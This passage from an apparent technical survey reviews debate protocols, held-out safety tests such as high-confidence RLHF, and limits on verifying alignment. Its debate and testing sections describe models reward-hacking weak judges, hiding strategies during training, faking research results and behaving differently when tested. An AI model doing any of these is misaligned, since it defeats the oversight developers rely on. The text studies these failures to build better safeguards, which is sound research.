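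Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of answers to them.
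4. Bob's new figures imply a new probability for the whole claim. Alice gains if it bears out what she said about his earlier one and loses if it points the other way.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats for d levels. At the bottom, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was off and whether she named the right direction.

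In the example, Bob starts with a probability near zero that the number is prime. He then says that exactly one interval contains the smallest factor and gives each interval a one-in-ten chance. Guessing earns Alice nothing on average, so she can profit only if she knows where this estimate is wrong, which would mean locating the factor herself.

### What the 2025 theorem promises

The new protocol works only for arguments whose conclusions are not too sensitive to errors in their subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most x, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρx. For example, suppose an argument concludes that most studies find a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. The conclusion changes only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, so ρ is 4, regardless of the number of studies. If a conclusion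 requires all q of its subclaims to be true, as in many mathematical proofs, ρ is q.

The theorem shows that if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) per debate, whatever Bob does. If she answers only a share p of questions correctly, some strategy for Bob limits her average to at most p/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error η, so wrong answers reduce her reward. In the equilibrium used here, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob plays his best response to it. When both players are close enough to this equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly.

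When an argument is unstable, Bob can still win against a false answer, but Alice may be unable to defend a true one. The protocol therefore handles obfuscated arguments by rejecting them along with some correct ones.

With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions. The guarantee requires both players to be within 0.0000024 of their best achievable payoffs, on a scale where the final judgement is worth up to 1. On all but about one question in 410,000, Alice must also be able to answer all the subclaims, and her argument must be stable.

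Each debate uses one human judgement, but training needs on the order of ρ^d debates, here about 1,000, before it produces a useful signal. With five subclaims at each level, the bound on Bob's computation is about 7 × 10¹⁷ times the length of the question, before any constant factor. The argument has only 3,125 claims at the bottom level, so people could check them all instead. The protocol takes less work than a full check only for very large problems whose arguments have a ρ far below q.

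An earlier preprint of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong. Three of the authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

### From an equilibrium to a trained model

These theorems describe the best strategies in a game. A trained network plays whatever strategy it had when training stopped, which may not be one of the best, so a developer needs further evidence before applying the theorems to it. Buhl and colleagues describe the evidence that is missing.

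Training has to converge to the right equilibrium. If neither model's reward is still improving, the pair may have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes do not help but a very different strategy would. The 2025 theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists but not how to find him, because its proof constructs him using the true answers at every step. A high reward for Alice is therefore reassuring only if the particular Bob she debates is strong.

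The models also have to explore different strategies during training. A model could avoid trying some strategies so that training never reinforces them, for instance by withholding a counterargument to keep people from learning it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One check they suggest is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that Alice was not exploration hacking. The check is weaker if the same network plays both roles, since Bob may be exploration hacking too.

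Finally, human errors must not be systematic. If 60% of people judge a step correctly, true answers still get more reward on average, and the mistakes cancel out over many debates. But if most people misjudge a certain kind of step, training rewards the false answer, and asking more people makes that outcome more certain. Debate can make this problem worse, because a dishonest model gains by steering the exchange towards the steps that people misjudge. Whether a protocol can tolerate a limited set of such errors was an open problem in the 2023 paper.

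A judge who sees only one subclaim can also miss faults in the argument as a whole. For example, Alice could change the meaning of a term from one subclaim to the next. Questioning separate copies of Alice would help reveal this, but the 2025 protocol does not include that step.

### Experiments with model judges

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on hard mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. One network played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The experimenters used the correct answers only to measure the results.

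At its peak, the model trained with debate solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only Alice's solution and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Debate helped more later in training. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

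Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, and when the judge was weakened further, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues restricted the players by capping critiques at up to 150 words, and they think debate training leads to judge hacking by default without restrictions.

The experiment also gives some evidence on convergence. When the experimenters paired earlier and later versions of the two players, neither player improved consistently after about 40% of training. Alice was still wrong on a quarter of the problems, so the players can stabilize without reaching a low error rate. The theorems do not cover this game because the judge read the whole solution and Alice did not break it into subclaims.

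Smaller studies suggest when a critic helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a benefit only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by sampling several arguments and keeping the best. Adding a critic raised accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of debating. For one pair of models, this did 6.3% better than debate when the judges were weakest, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger groups of judges.

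### Experiments with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Each judge chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. In the comparison condition, a single model argued for one of the statements, which could be the false one, and answered the judge's questions.

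| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not. Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Confidence helped to identify the better judgements. Across this and a related condition, 75% of judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, but these were only 28% of the total.

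A second human experiment tested for the systematic errors that the theorems exclude. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical device (anchoring on early information, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length), while the underlying evidence stayed the same. The devices were used equally often for the true and the false accusation. They moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

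The experimenters kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six model judges, so a typical use of jargon may have less effect. But training would also select whatever sways the judge, through a much more intensive search. The study was too small to show which of the four devices works.

### Cheap mistakes and irreversible ones

Even if every condition held, the 2025 theorem would bound only the average error rate. That is enough in a low-stakes setting, where the developer can correct the model before its cheap mistakes add up. Suppose the worst decision costs c, the developer retrains the model after every k decisions, and training leaves an error rate of ε. Buhl and colleagues give a bound on the total loss over T decisions that is proportional to

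c·k·√T + c·ε·T.

For a million decisions with k = 100 and ε = 1%, this comes to 110,000c, ignoring a constant factor. That is 11 cents per decision if c is one dollar, but the bound guarantees nothing useful if c is the destruction of a power grid. Retraining cannot help either, because the first such mistake cannot be undone. An average also does not restrict which decisions the errors fall on, so a model with harmful aims could behave well on ordinary tasks and fail only on the critical one.

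Buhl and colleagues build a safety case on the low-stakes version. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their setting, a model does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The model works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and is then reset. The company uses debate to judge each of the model's actions, keeps training the model throughout, and uses the paper only if it passes several further debates.

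The argument assumes that effective sabotage takes at least Z bad actions in one session. If a session has 500 actions and the error rate is 0.1%, it contains half a bad action on average. If Z is 20, Markov's inequality then implies that at most 2.5% of sessions can contain enough bad actions for sabotage. If Z is 1, that limit rises to 50%. Repeating the checks on the paper adds less protection than one would expect from the number of checks, because a claim that exploits a human bias may pass every time.

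For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating candidate actions before the system carries them out, but say this would not fully close the gap. They also conclude that even the low-stakes argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the approach by comparing it with established safety engineering. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases mostly try to justify a system after developers have built it.

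## Safety tests on held-out data before release

The guarantees for debate and learned rewards describe what training produces when it works as the theory assumes. A developer can also test the finished model and release it only if it passes. The guarantee then comes from the test, so the developer needs no theory of how the model learned.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build such a test into the learning algorithm. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

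### The Seldonian design

A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. The user supplies a measure g of unwanted behaviour, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability δ.
2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
3. It uses the first part to choose one candidate policy that performs well and looks likely to pass the test.
4. On the second part, it computes an upper limit on the candidate's g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
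5. If the limit is zero or below, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The user has to recognise unwanted behaviour but does not have to know which policies cause it. In the insulin example, a medical researcher could mark the dangerously low readings in past blood sugar data, as UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* explains. In 200 simulated trials, the algorithm improved on the old dosing policy with one to five months of data, and it never made low blood sugar more common. An ordinary learning algorithm often did, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar.

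The split prevents the algorithm from choosing a policy because it happened to score well on the test data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced an early version of the design, which uses a fifth of the data to search for a policy and the rest for a single test.

Their test was harder to run than one for a chat assistant, where the developer can have the candidate answer the held-out prompts. Their data came from an old policy, so they had to reweight each recorded run by how much more or less likely the new policy was to make the same choices. The weighted results vary widely, which makes the limits loose. In a simple simulated driving task, the strictest version of the test approved improvements with 900 runs but never with 50.

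### What δ measures

The number δ limits how often the whole procedure returns an unacceptable policy. Among the policies that pass the test, the unacceptable share can be much higher than δ. Suppose δ is 0.1 and that, out of 1,000 training runs, 990 produce a candidate slightly over the limit and 10 produce a good one. About 99 of the bad candidates could pass by luck. If all 10 good ones also pass, 99 of the 109 released policies would be unacceptable, even though the guarantee holds. Candidates far over the limit would almost never pass.

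Retraining and retesting after a failed test also weakens the guarantee. Over k rounds, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can be as high as kδ, even with fresh test data each time. At δ = 0.1, this bound reaches 1 by the tenth round and no longer guarantees anything. The 2015 paper gave the bound as 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. A developer who fixes the number of candidate policies in advance can divide δ among them. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) does this for policies that control an agent working with unfamiliar partners.

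### When the algorithm returns no solution

"No Solution Found" can mean that there was too little data for the chosen δ, or that no policy could meet the user's demands. Counting this outcome as safe is reasonable if the user can keep an existing policy that works. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not be viable where the system has to make some other decision.

For a chat assistant, the obvious fallback, the model before safety training, may be more dangerous than the safety-trained one. In the experiments in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), people judged 53% of the starting model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful. A developer who reverts to such a model satisfies the theorem without protecting anyone. Keeping the assistant offline would be safe, but then no one could use it.

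The outcome also doesn't help repair a model. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but cannot regulate one that someone else has already trained.

### Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues' High-confidence RLHF applies the Seldonian design to language models. It builds on Safe RLHF, in which people compare each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harm comparisons train a cost model that gives more harmful answers higher scores.

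Dai and colleagues first state the goal as maximising reward while keeping the cost of every possible answer at or below 0. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a limit on every answer, they limit the average cost instead. The algorithm maximises reward minus λ times cost, raising the weight λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowering it when it is under.

After three rounds of Safe RLHF training, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. However, Safe RLHF has no step that establishes, with a stated confidence, that the trained model meets the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two related algorithms converge at a known rate, including for conversations with no fixed end. A developer would still have to check whether a particular training run had converged.

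### The high-confidence version

Chittepu and colleagues add a safety test on held-out prompts and train against a stricter limit, so that the candidate is likely to pass. The training constraint is

mean cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the highest average cost the user will accept. The factor K is

K = 4 × t_B/√B + 2 × t_n/√n.

Here B is the number of answers in a training batch and n is the number of test prompts. t_B and t_n come from Student's t-distribution and are about 1.28 to 1.29 at δ = 0.1 for the sizes used below. The multipliers 4 and 2 worked well in experiments. They make the constraint deliberately pessimistic, because a model looks better on the prompts it trained on than on new ones. With a batch of 128 answers and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.50, so if the standard deviation is 4, training aims for an average cost 2 points below the threshold.

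The candidate then answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. If m is the mean score and s the standard deviation, the upper limit from the t-test is

U = m + t_n × s/√n.

The algorithm returns the candidate if U ≤ τ. Suppose a candidate has a mean cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4 on 4,000 prompts, with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0. The margin added to the mean is 1.28 × 4/63.2, or about 0.08, so U is about −0.42. The candidate passes even though it missed the training target of −2, because the test doesn't use that target.

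The proof takes a few lines. Let c be the candidate's true average cost over all prompts from the same source. The algorithm makes an error only if it returns a candidate with c > τ, and it returns a candidate only if U ≤ τ. Every error therefore means that c > U, so

P(error) ≤ P(c > U) ≤ δ.

The last step holds because U is a valid upper limit for any candidate fixed before the test. The test prompts were not used in training, so their scores are independent, unbiased measurements of c. The proof holds for any training algorithm and network size, whether or not optimisation succeeded.

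### The t-test and the stricter alternative

The t-test is exact only if the sample mean is normally distributed, which Chittepu and colleagues assume in their theorem. By the standards of the 2019 paper by Thomas and colleagues, this makes the result "quasi-Seldonian", meaning that it relies on a reasonable but false assumption. Thomas and colleagues warn against calling such an algorithm fully Seldonian by restricting the theorem to normally distributed data, since real data will be only approximately normal.

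With 4,000 prompts the approximation is usually good, but it can fail when a few answers have very large costs. The 2015 paper tested the t-test on data with a long upper tail and found error rates no higher than the permitted 5%. The skew was harmless there because the test needed a lower limit on performance. An upper limit on cost can be too low, because a sample that misses the rare large values has too small a mean and standard deviation.

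Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption but needs a known range for the scores. If costs lie between −20 and 20, the margin for the same candidate is 0.68 instead of 0.08. The limit becomes +0.18, and the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The candidate would need about 7,400 prompts to pass with the same mean. A cost model's scores have no natural range, so a developer would have to cap them, and the test would then count all harm beyond the cap as equally bad.

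### Experiments with small models

Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, they ran the whole procedure 30 times with the smallest model at δ = 0.1, resampling 1,000 training examples each time. They found no failures when they tested the results on a large separate dataset.

If the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would put the true failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just inside the permitted 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the same training without the test would also have had no failures. The experiment shows that the pessimistic constraint produced low-cost models, but only the proof supports the claim that the test catches bad ones.

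They also compared the method with Safe RLHF at five thresholds, using a model with 3 billion parameters, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 test prompts. Each entry shows whether the average cost on a large separate dataset was within the threshold.

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| High-confidence RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

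Each entry comes from a single trial, so the table cannot show how often either method fails.

Finally, a language model compared the two methods' answers. The published results call these GPT-4 win rates, although the judge was the smaller gpt-4o-mini.

| Model and criterion | High-confidence RLHF wins | Tie | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B), overall, safety prompts | 27.7% | 55.4% | 16.9% |
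| Llama 3.2 (3B), helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), overall, safety prompts | 34.9% | 44.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons used 100 prompts each. Excluding ties, the lead in helpfulness is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the lead in harmlessness is borderline. The stricter limit on harm therefore improved helpfulness more clearly than harmlessness, which is somewhat surprising. The two methods used different optimisation algorithms, which may account for part of the difference.

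### What a pass guarantees

The theorem bounds the average cost that the learned cost model assigns to the candidate's answers, over prompts from the same source as the test prompts. The probability that the procedure returns a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, over random draws of the data. This assumes that the prompts are independent, the sample mean is roughly normal and the fallback is harmless. Each part of this guarantee allows for harm that the test does not measure.

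The first problem is that the cost model may misjudge harm. Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on data from all three rounds, and it matched people's harm rankings on 70.4% of pairs and their safety labels on 85.8% of answers. Some of this error comes from disagreement among people, since crowdworkers agreed with each other on only 66.5% of safety comparisons.

Holding out prompts does not correct these errors, because the same cost model scores the answers in training and in the test. Training favors any style of answer that the cost model scores as less costly than it is, and the cost model makes the same mistake in the test. Using a separate cost model for the test would help only to the extent that it made different mistakes.

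A more direct remedy is to have people label the test answers, which is close to how the original Seldonian interface worked. If people judged 98 of 4,000 answers harmful, or 2.45%, Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.1 would give an upper limit of about 4.1% on the true rate. This limit does not depend on a cost model, but it requires 4,000 human judgements for every candidate, and any labelling mistakes affect it. For answers that people cannot evaluate unaided, the developer again needs something like debate.

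### The meaning of a threshold of zero

Comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant, so they do not determine where zero lies. If every cost in the worked example were 0.5 higher, the mean would be 0 and the upper limit 0.08, and the same candidate would fail.

Safe RLHF uses extra labels to set the zero point of its cost scale. Crowdworkers mark each answer as safe or harmful, checking 14 categories of harm. The training loss then treats a harmful answer as if it had been judged more harmful than an imaginary answer with a cost of 0, and a safe answer as if it had been judged less harmful. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with cost c is then harmful with probability 1/(1 + exp(−c)), so an answer with a cost of 0 is equally likely to be harmful or safe.

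Chittepu and colleagues leave out these extra terms and train the cost model on comparisons alone. The zero point of its scores therefore depends on how the network was initialized and how training happened to proceed, so neither their threshold of 0 nor those from −4 to −12 correspond to a defined level of harm. The theorem is still correct, but a user has no principled way to choose τ.

Restoring the safety labels would solve this. A developer could also subtract the cost of a reference model's answer to the same prompt, which cancels the constant. A pass would then mean the new model is no more harmful on average than the reference model, much like the requirement in the insulin simulation. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines safe policy improvement similarly, allowing the new policy to be worse than the existing one by up to a chosen amount.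 The comparison is reassuring only if the reference model was acceptable.

### Harm that an average conceals

Even with a perfect cost model and a meaningful zero, an average cost below 0 allows many harmful answers. If the costs in the worked example follow a normal distribution, 45% of the answers score above 0 and the candidate still passes. In the experiments, 97% to 99% of each model's answers scored below 0, but the guarantee did not require rates that high.

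The user can set a stricter requirement by changing g. Replacing each cost above 0 with 1, and every other cost with 0, turns the average into the share of harmful answers. The upper limit for the worked candidate would then be about 46%, above any sensible threshold. Thomas and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which a tumour classifier is acceptable only if its probability of a false negative is at most 0.1%.

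A limit on the share of harmful answers gives a rude remark the same weight as instructions for making a poison. To account for severity, a developer can score each answer for harm and limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average score of the worst answers, for example the worst 1%. Suppose the limit is 0, and 999 answers in 1,000 score −0.6 while the other scores 20. The overall average is about −0.58, well below the limit, but the worst 1% average 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.46, which exceeds it.

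Thomas and colleagues note that standard methods for reducing tail risk usually lack practical guarantees. A held-out test could provide a guarantee, but it would have less data to work with. The worst 1% of 4,000 answers is 40 answers, and only about four of those would be severe in this example. If severe answers occurred once in 100,000 prompts, there would be a 96% chance that none appeared in the test.

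### When the prompts change

A passing result applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become more common after release, but leave this problem to future work.

A modest change in the mix of prompts can put a model over the limit. Suppose 5% of the test prompts in the worked example were attempts at misuse, with an average cost of 5.2, and the rest had an average cost of −0.8. The overall average is −0.5, as before. If attempts at misuse exceed about 13% of prompts after release, the average rises above the limit of 0, even though the model responds to each kind of prompt as it did in testing. At 15%, the average is +0.1.

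Developers can guard against this kind of change by testing each category of prompt separately and dividing δ among the tests. In the example, the misuse category would fail its test. If every category passes, the average stays within the threshold however the proportions change, as long as the prompts within each category stay the same. They don't stay the same when users invent new ways of asking, and developers cannot learn from old test prompts how the model will respond to the new ones.

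## Whether alignment can be verified by questions, tests or inspection

A safety test on held-out prompts covers only prompts from the source it sampled. To verify that a system is aligned, a tester has to show that it chooses well in every situation, including those not in the test. This requires an assumption that links the system's answers in the test to its behaviour elsewhere. Brown and colleagues' definition of ε-value alignment requires a small policy loss in every state, and they found an assumption strong enough to make a short test conclusive. They compare the test to a driving test, because the tester prepares it once and can then give it to any robot.

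### The aligned reward set

Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are best under its own reward. They also assume that this reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's reward, though the weights may differ. The robot is aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the person's. The rewards that meet this condition form the aligned reward set. Requiring equal weights would reject too many robots, because infinitely many rewards produce the same behaviour.

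In the tea example, let f be the robot's weight for a full cup and x its weight for a spilled one. From the kitchen, the hall has feature counts of (0.81, 0) and the carpet has (0.72, 0.18), so the robot prefers the hall when

0.81f > 0.72f + 0.18x, or f > 2x.

The person's weights are 10 and −10, so the hall is the right choice and any robot with f > 2x is aligned. The inequality has to be strict because the routes tie at f = 10 and x = 5, and a rational robot could then take either. A robot whose weights are all zero could also take either route.

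In a larger environment, the tester writes one such inequality for every state s, every best action a and every worse action b:

w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.

Here w is the vector of the robot's weights, and Φ(s, a) is the vector of discounted feature totals from taking action a in state s and then following the person's best policy. Many of these inequalities are redundant and can be removed with a linear program. The tester can then check any rational robot against the rest without working out how that robot would act.

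A robot that satisfies every inequality is certainly aligned, but some aligned robots fail the test. Suppose the person likes two halls equally and prefers both to the carpet, while the robot prefers the left hall to the carpet and the carpet to the right hall. The robot always takes the left hall, so the person loses nothing, but it fails because the answer key requires it to prefer both halls to the carpet.

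### From inequalities to questions

The main theorem shows that a tester can verify exact alignment with any of four kinds of question. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that can follow a single action.

| What the robot reveals | Questions needed | Tea example |
|---|---|---|
| All its reward weights | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k | 2 |
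| The values it assigns to states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | 6 |
| Which of two runs it prefers | Grows with the logarithm of the precision | 2 |

The tester can recover rewards from values because the reward in a state is the value of an action there minus γ times the average value of the next state. By contrast, each answer to a preference question gives an inequality directly. In the tea example, if the robot prefers a full cup after one step to a full cup after two, then f is positive. If it also prefers a full cup after eight steps to a spilled one after one step, then 0.43f > 0.9x, or f > 2.09x. Together these answers imply f > 2x, but the test rejects a few aligned robots close to the boundary.

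Passing the test gives an unusually strong guarantee that policy loss, measured by the person's own reward, is zero with certainty in every state of the environment. Its weak points are the assumptions that the robot answers truthfully and that its reward includes only things the person has thought of. A robot that recognises the test could report weights of 10 and −10 and then cross the carpet. A truthful robot could also pass and still cross the carpet if its reward included something the person had not thought of, such as a bonus for driving on soft floors.

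Brown and colleagues consider shared features their biggest assumption. They point out that the features can be as complex as those a neural network learns, and that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain a person's behaviour and ask for new ones. This helps when the robot lacks a feature the person uses, but less when the robot has one the person doesn't know about.

### Two environments for an infinite family

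A robot that passes a test in one building may later have to work in another. A second theorem covers every environment with the same states and true reward, even if the actions, their effects, the starting states and the discount factor differ. If the tester can construct any environment, two test environments are enough to determine whether a rational robot is ε-value aligned across this infinite family.

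Part of the proof shows that if the robot's reward differs from the person's by at most e in every state, the robot loses at most 2e/(1 − γ). This bound has the same form as the feature-mismatch term in Syed and Schapire's theorem. To keep the loss within ε, the tester therefore only has to check that the two rewards differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state.

An example with two gambles shows why two environments can be enough. Suppose the worst state is worth 0, the best is worth 1, and the person values a lukewarm cup at 0.6. One environment lets the robot choose between keeping the lukewarm cup and taking a gamble with a 61% chance of the best state and a 39% chance of the worst. The other offers the same choice, except that the chance of the best state is 59% and the chance of the worst is 41%. A robot that gambles only in the first environment must value the lukewarm cup between 0.59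 and 0.61, unless it is indifferent to everything. The same two environments can offer a similar choice in every other state. A learner that did not already know the value was 0.6 would have to search for it, so learning a reward takes more queries as the number of states and the required precision grow.

However, each of these two queries requires the robot's entire policy, with an action for every state, so the test is short only in the number of environments it uses. It also assumes that the tester can build any environment, which few can do.

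### Results on grids and in simulated driving

In one of Brown and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot on an island earns 50 for reaching a goal, loses 1 for each ordinary cell and loses 50 for entering water. Two preference questions are enough to verify the alignment of any rational robot there. One tests whether it would rather reach the goal than wander, and the other whether it would rather cross land than water. On random grids of various sizes, there were no errors with exams based on weights or preferences.

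Another kind of exam asks only which action the robot would take in selected states. The most accurate version tested picks states along runs that would teach a learner the most about the reward. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, and it needed fewer questions than a method that picks the states where a wrong action would lose the most reward.

The driving experiment did not assume that the person can write down a reward. An algorithm asked the person to compare pairs of runs, then selected an exam from the answers. With a simulated person, the best exams classified every test reward correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 comparisons. Collecting more than 50 comparisons improved the results little. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the exam was right 72% of the time, which is too low for certification. People's comparisons may be inconsistent, or the chosen features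 may not fit their values.

### When the tester sees only actions

Unless we assume that a robot is rational, no finite number of observed actions can verify that it is exactly aligned. A robot that chooses at random may happen to choose well every time somebody looks. If it wrongly crosses the carpet on 1% of trips, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 independent checks and a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000, and no number of checks reduces that chance to zero.

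This result rules out only certainty about exact alignment. The robot in the example has a policy loss of just 0.027. A tester who accepts a small loss and a small chance of error can use a statistical bound instead. A tester who can read the probability of every action in every state of a finite environment can verify exact alignment. Developers can read a language model's next-word probabilities, but not for every possible prompt.

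### Systems that behave alike in every test

A different obstacle remains even if the tester knows exactly how a system behaves in every tested situation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls it normative indistinguishability. The theorem has three conditions:

- The test covers a finite set of situations.
- Systems may react to signs that a test is under way.
- At least two candidate systems behave identically in the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

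If two systems give the same replies with the same probabilities in a set of situations, no test of behaviour in those situations can tell them apart, however many times it is repeated. The probability of a test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's prompts and the system's replies. Every transcript is therefore equally likely under both systems, and so is every score computed from the transcripts.

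The third condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the theorem cannot show that any real model behaves this way or how likely it is. It does show that passing a test doesn't change the odds that a model is aligned rather than misbehaving only outside tests. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is aligned, a 9% chance that it misbehaves openly and a 1% chance that it misbehaves only outside tests. If a thorough test rules out open misbehaviour, the probability of alignment rises to 98.9%. More tests of the same kind will not reduce the remaining 1.1%.

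Brown and colleagues' exam avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's reward has the same features as the person's. This excludes a robot that uses the hall during tests and the carpet otherwise. Such a robot could be perfectly rational, but its reward would have to include a feature for being tested, which the person's reward lacks.

Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to show that a language model can behave conditionally. After ordinary supervised training, the model complied when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the same intention was only implicit. The experiment does not show that training would produce such a model by accident.

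A conditional system need not be deceptive either. In a toy example, an agent must cross a grid containing fatal lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails beside a bridge, but only half the layouts used later do. One agent avoids lava everywhere, another relies on the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. All three pass every test. Removing the guardrails from some test layouts would expose the two unsafe agents, but the tester would first have to guess that the guardrails were the cue.

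### How far behaviour can differ between test and use

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on the difference. Let Z be everything the system observes, and let I be the mutual information between Z and the setting, which measures how much the observations reveal about whether the system is in a test or in use. If the two settings are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any kind of behaviour can differ between them by at most

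√(2I).

The system can react to the setting only through what it observes, so its actions cannot depend on the setting more strongly than its observations do. Suppose the only difference between testing and use is a cue that identifies the setting correctly 60% of the time. Then I is 0.020 and the limit is 0.20, so a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time in tests could give them up to 21% of the time in use. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to 0.86. To keep the limit to one percentage point, the cue must be right at most 50.5% of the time.

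This result is useful because if a test looks exactly like real use, the model's behaviour in the test must carry over to real use. But Z includes every difference between test prompts and real ones, such as their topics and length, so the bound is vacuous when the two sets of prompts are easy to tell apart, even if the model has no tendency to exploit the difference.

### Inspecting the program instead

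Santos-Grueiro argues that telling such systems apart requires evidence beyond their inputs and outputs. A tester could inspect the system itself, but computability theory limits inspection too. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies this to alignment and concludes that no checker for fully general AI systems can be sound (never clears an unsafe system), complete (clears every safe one) and tractable (finishes in a practical time) all at once.

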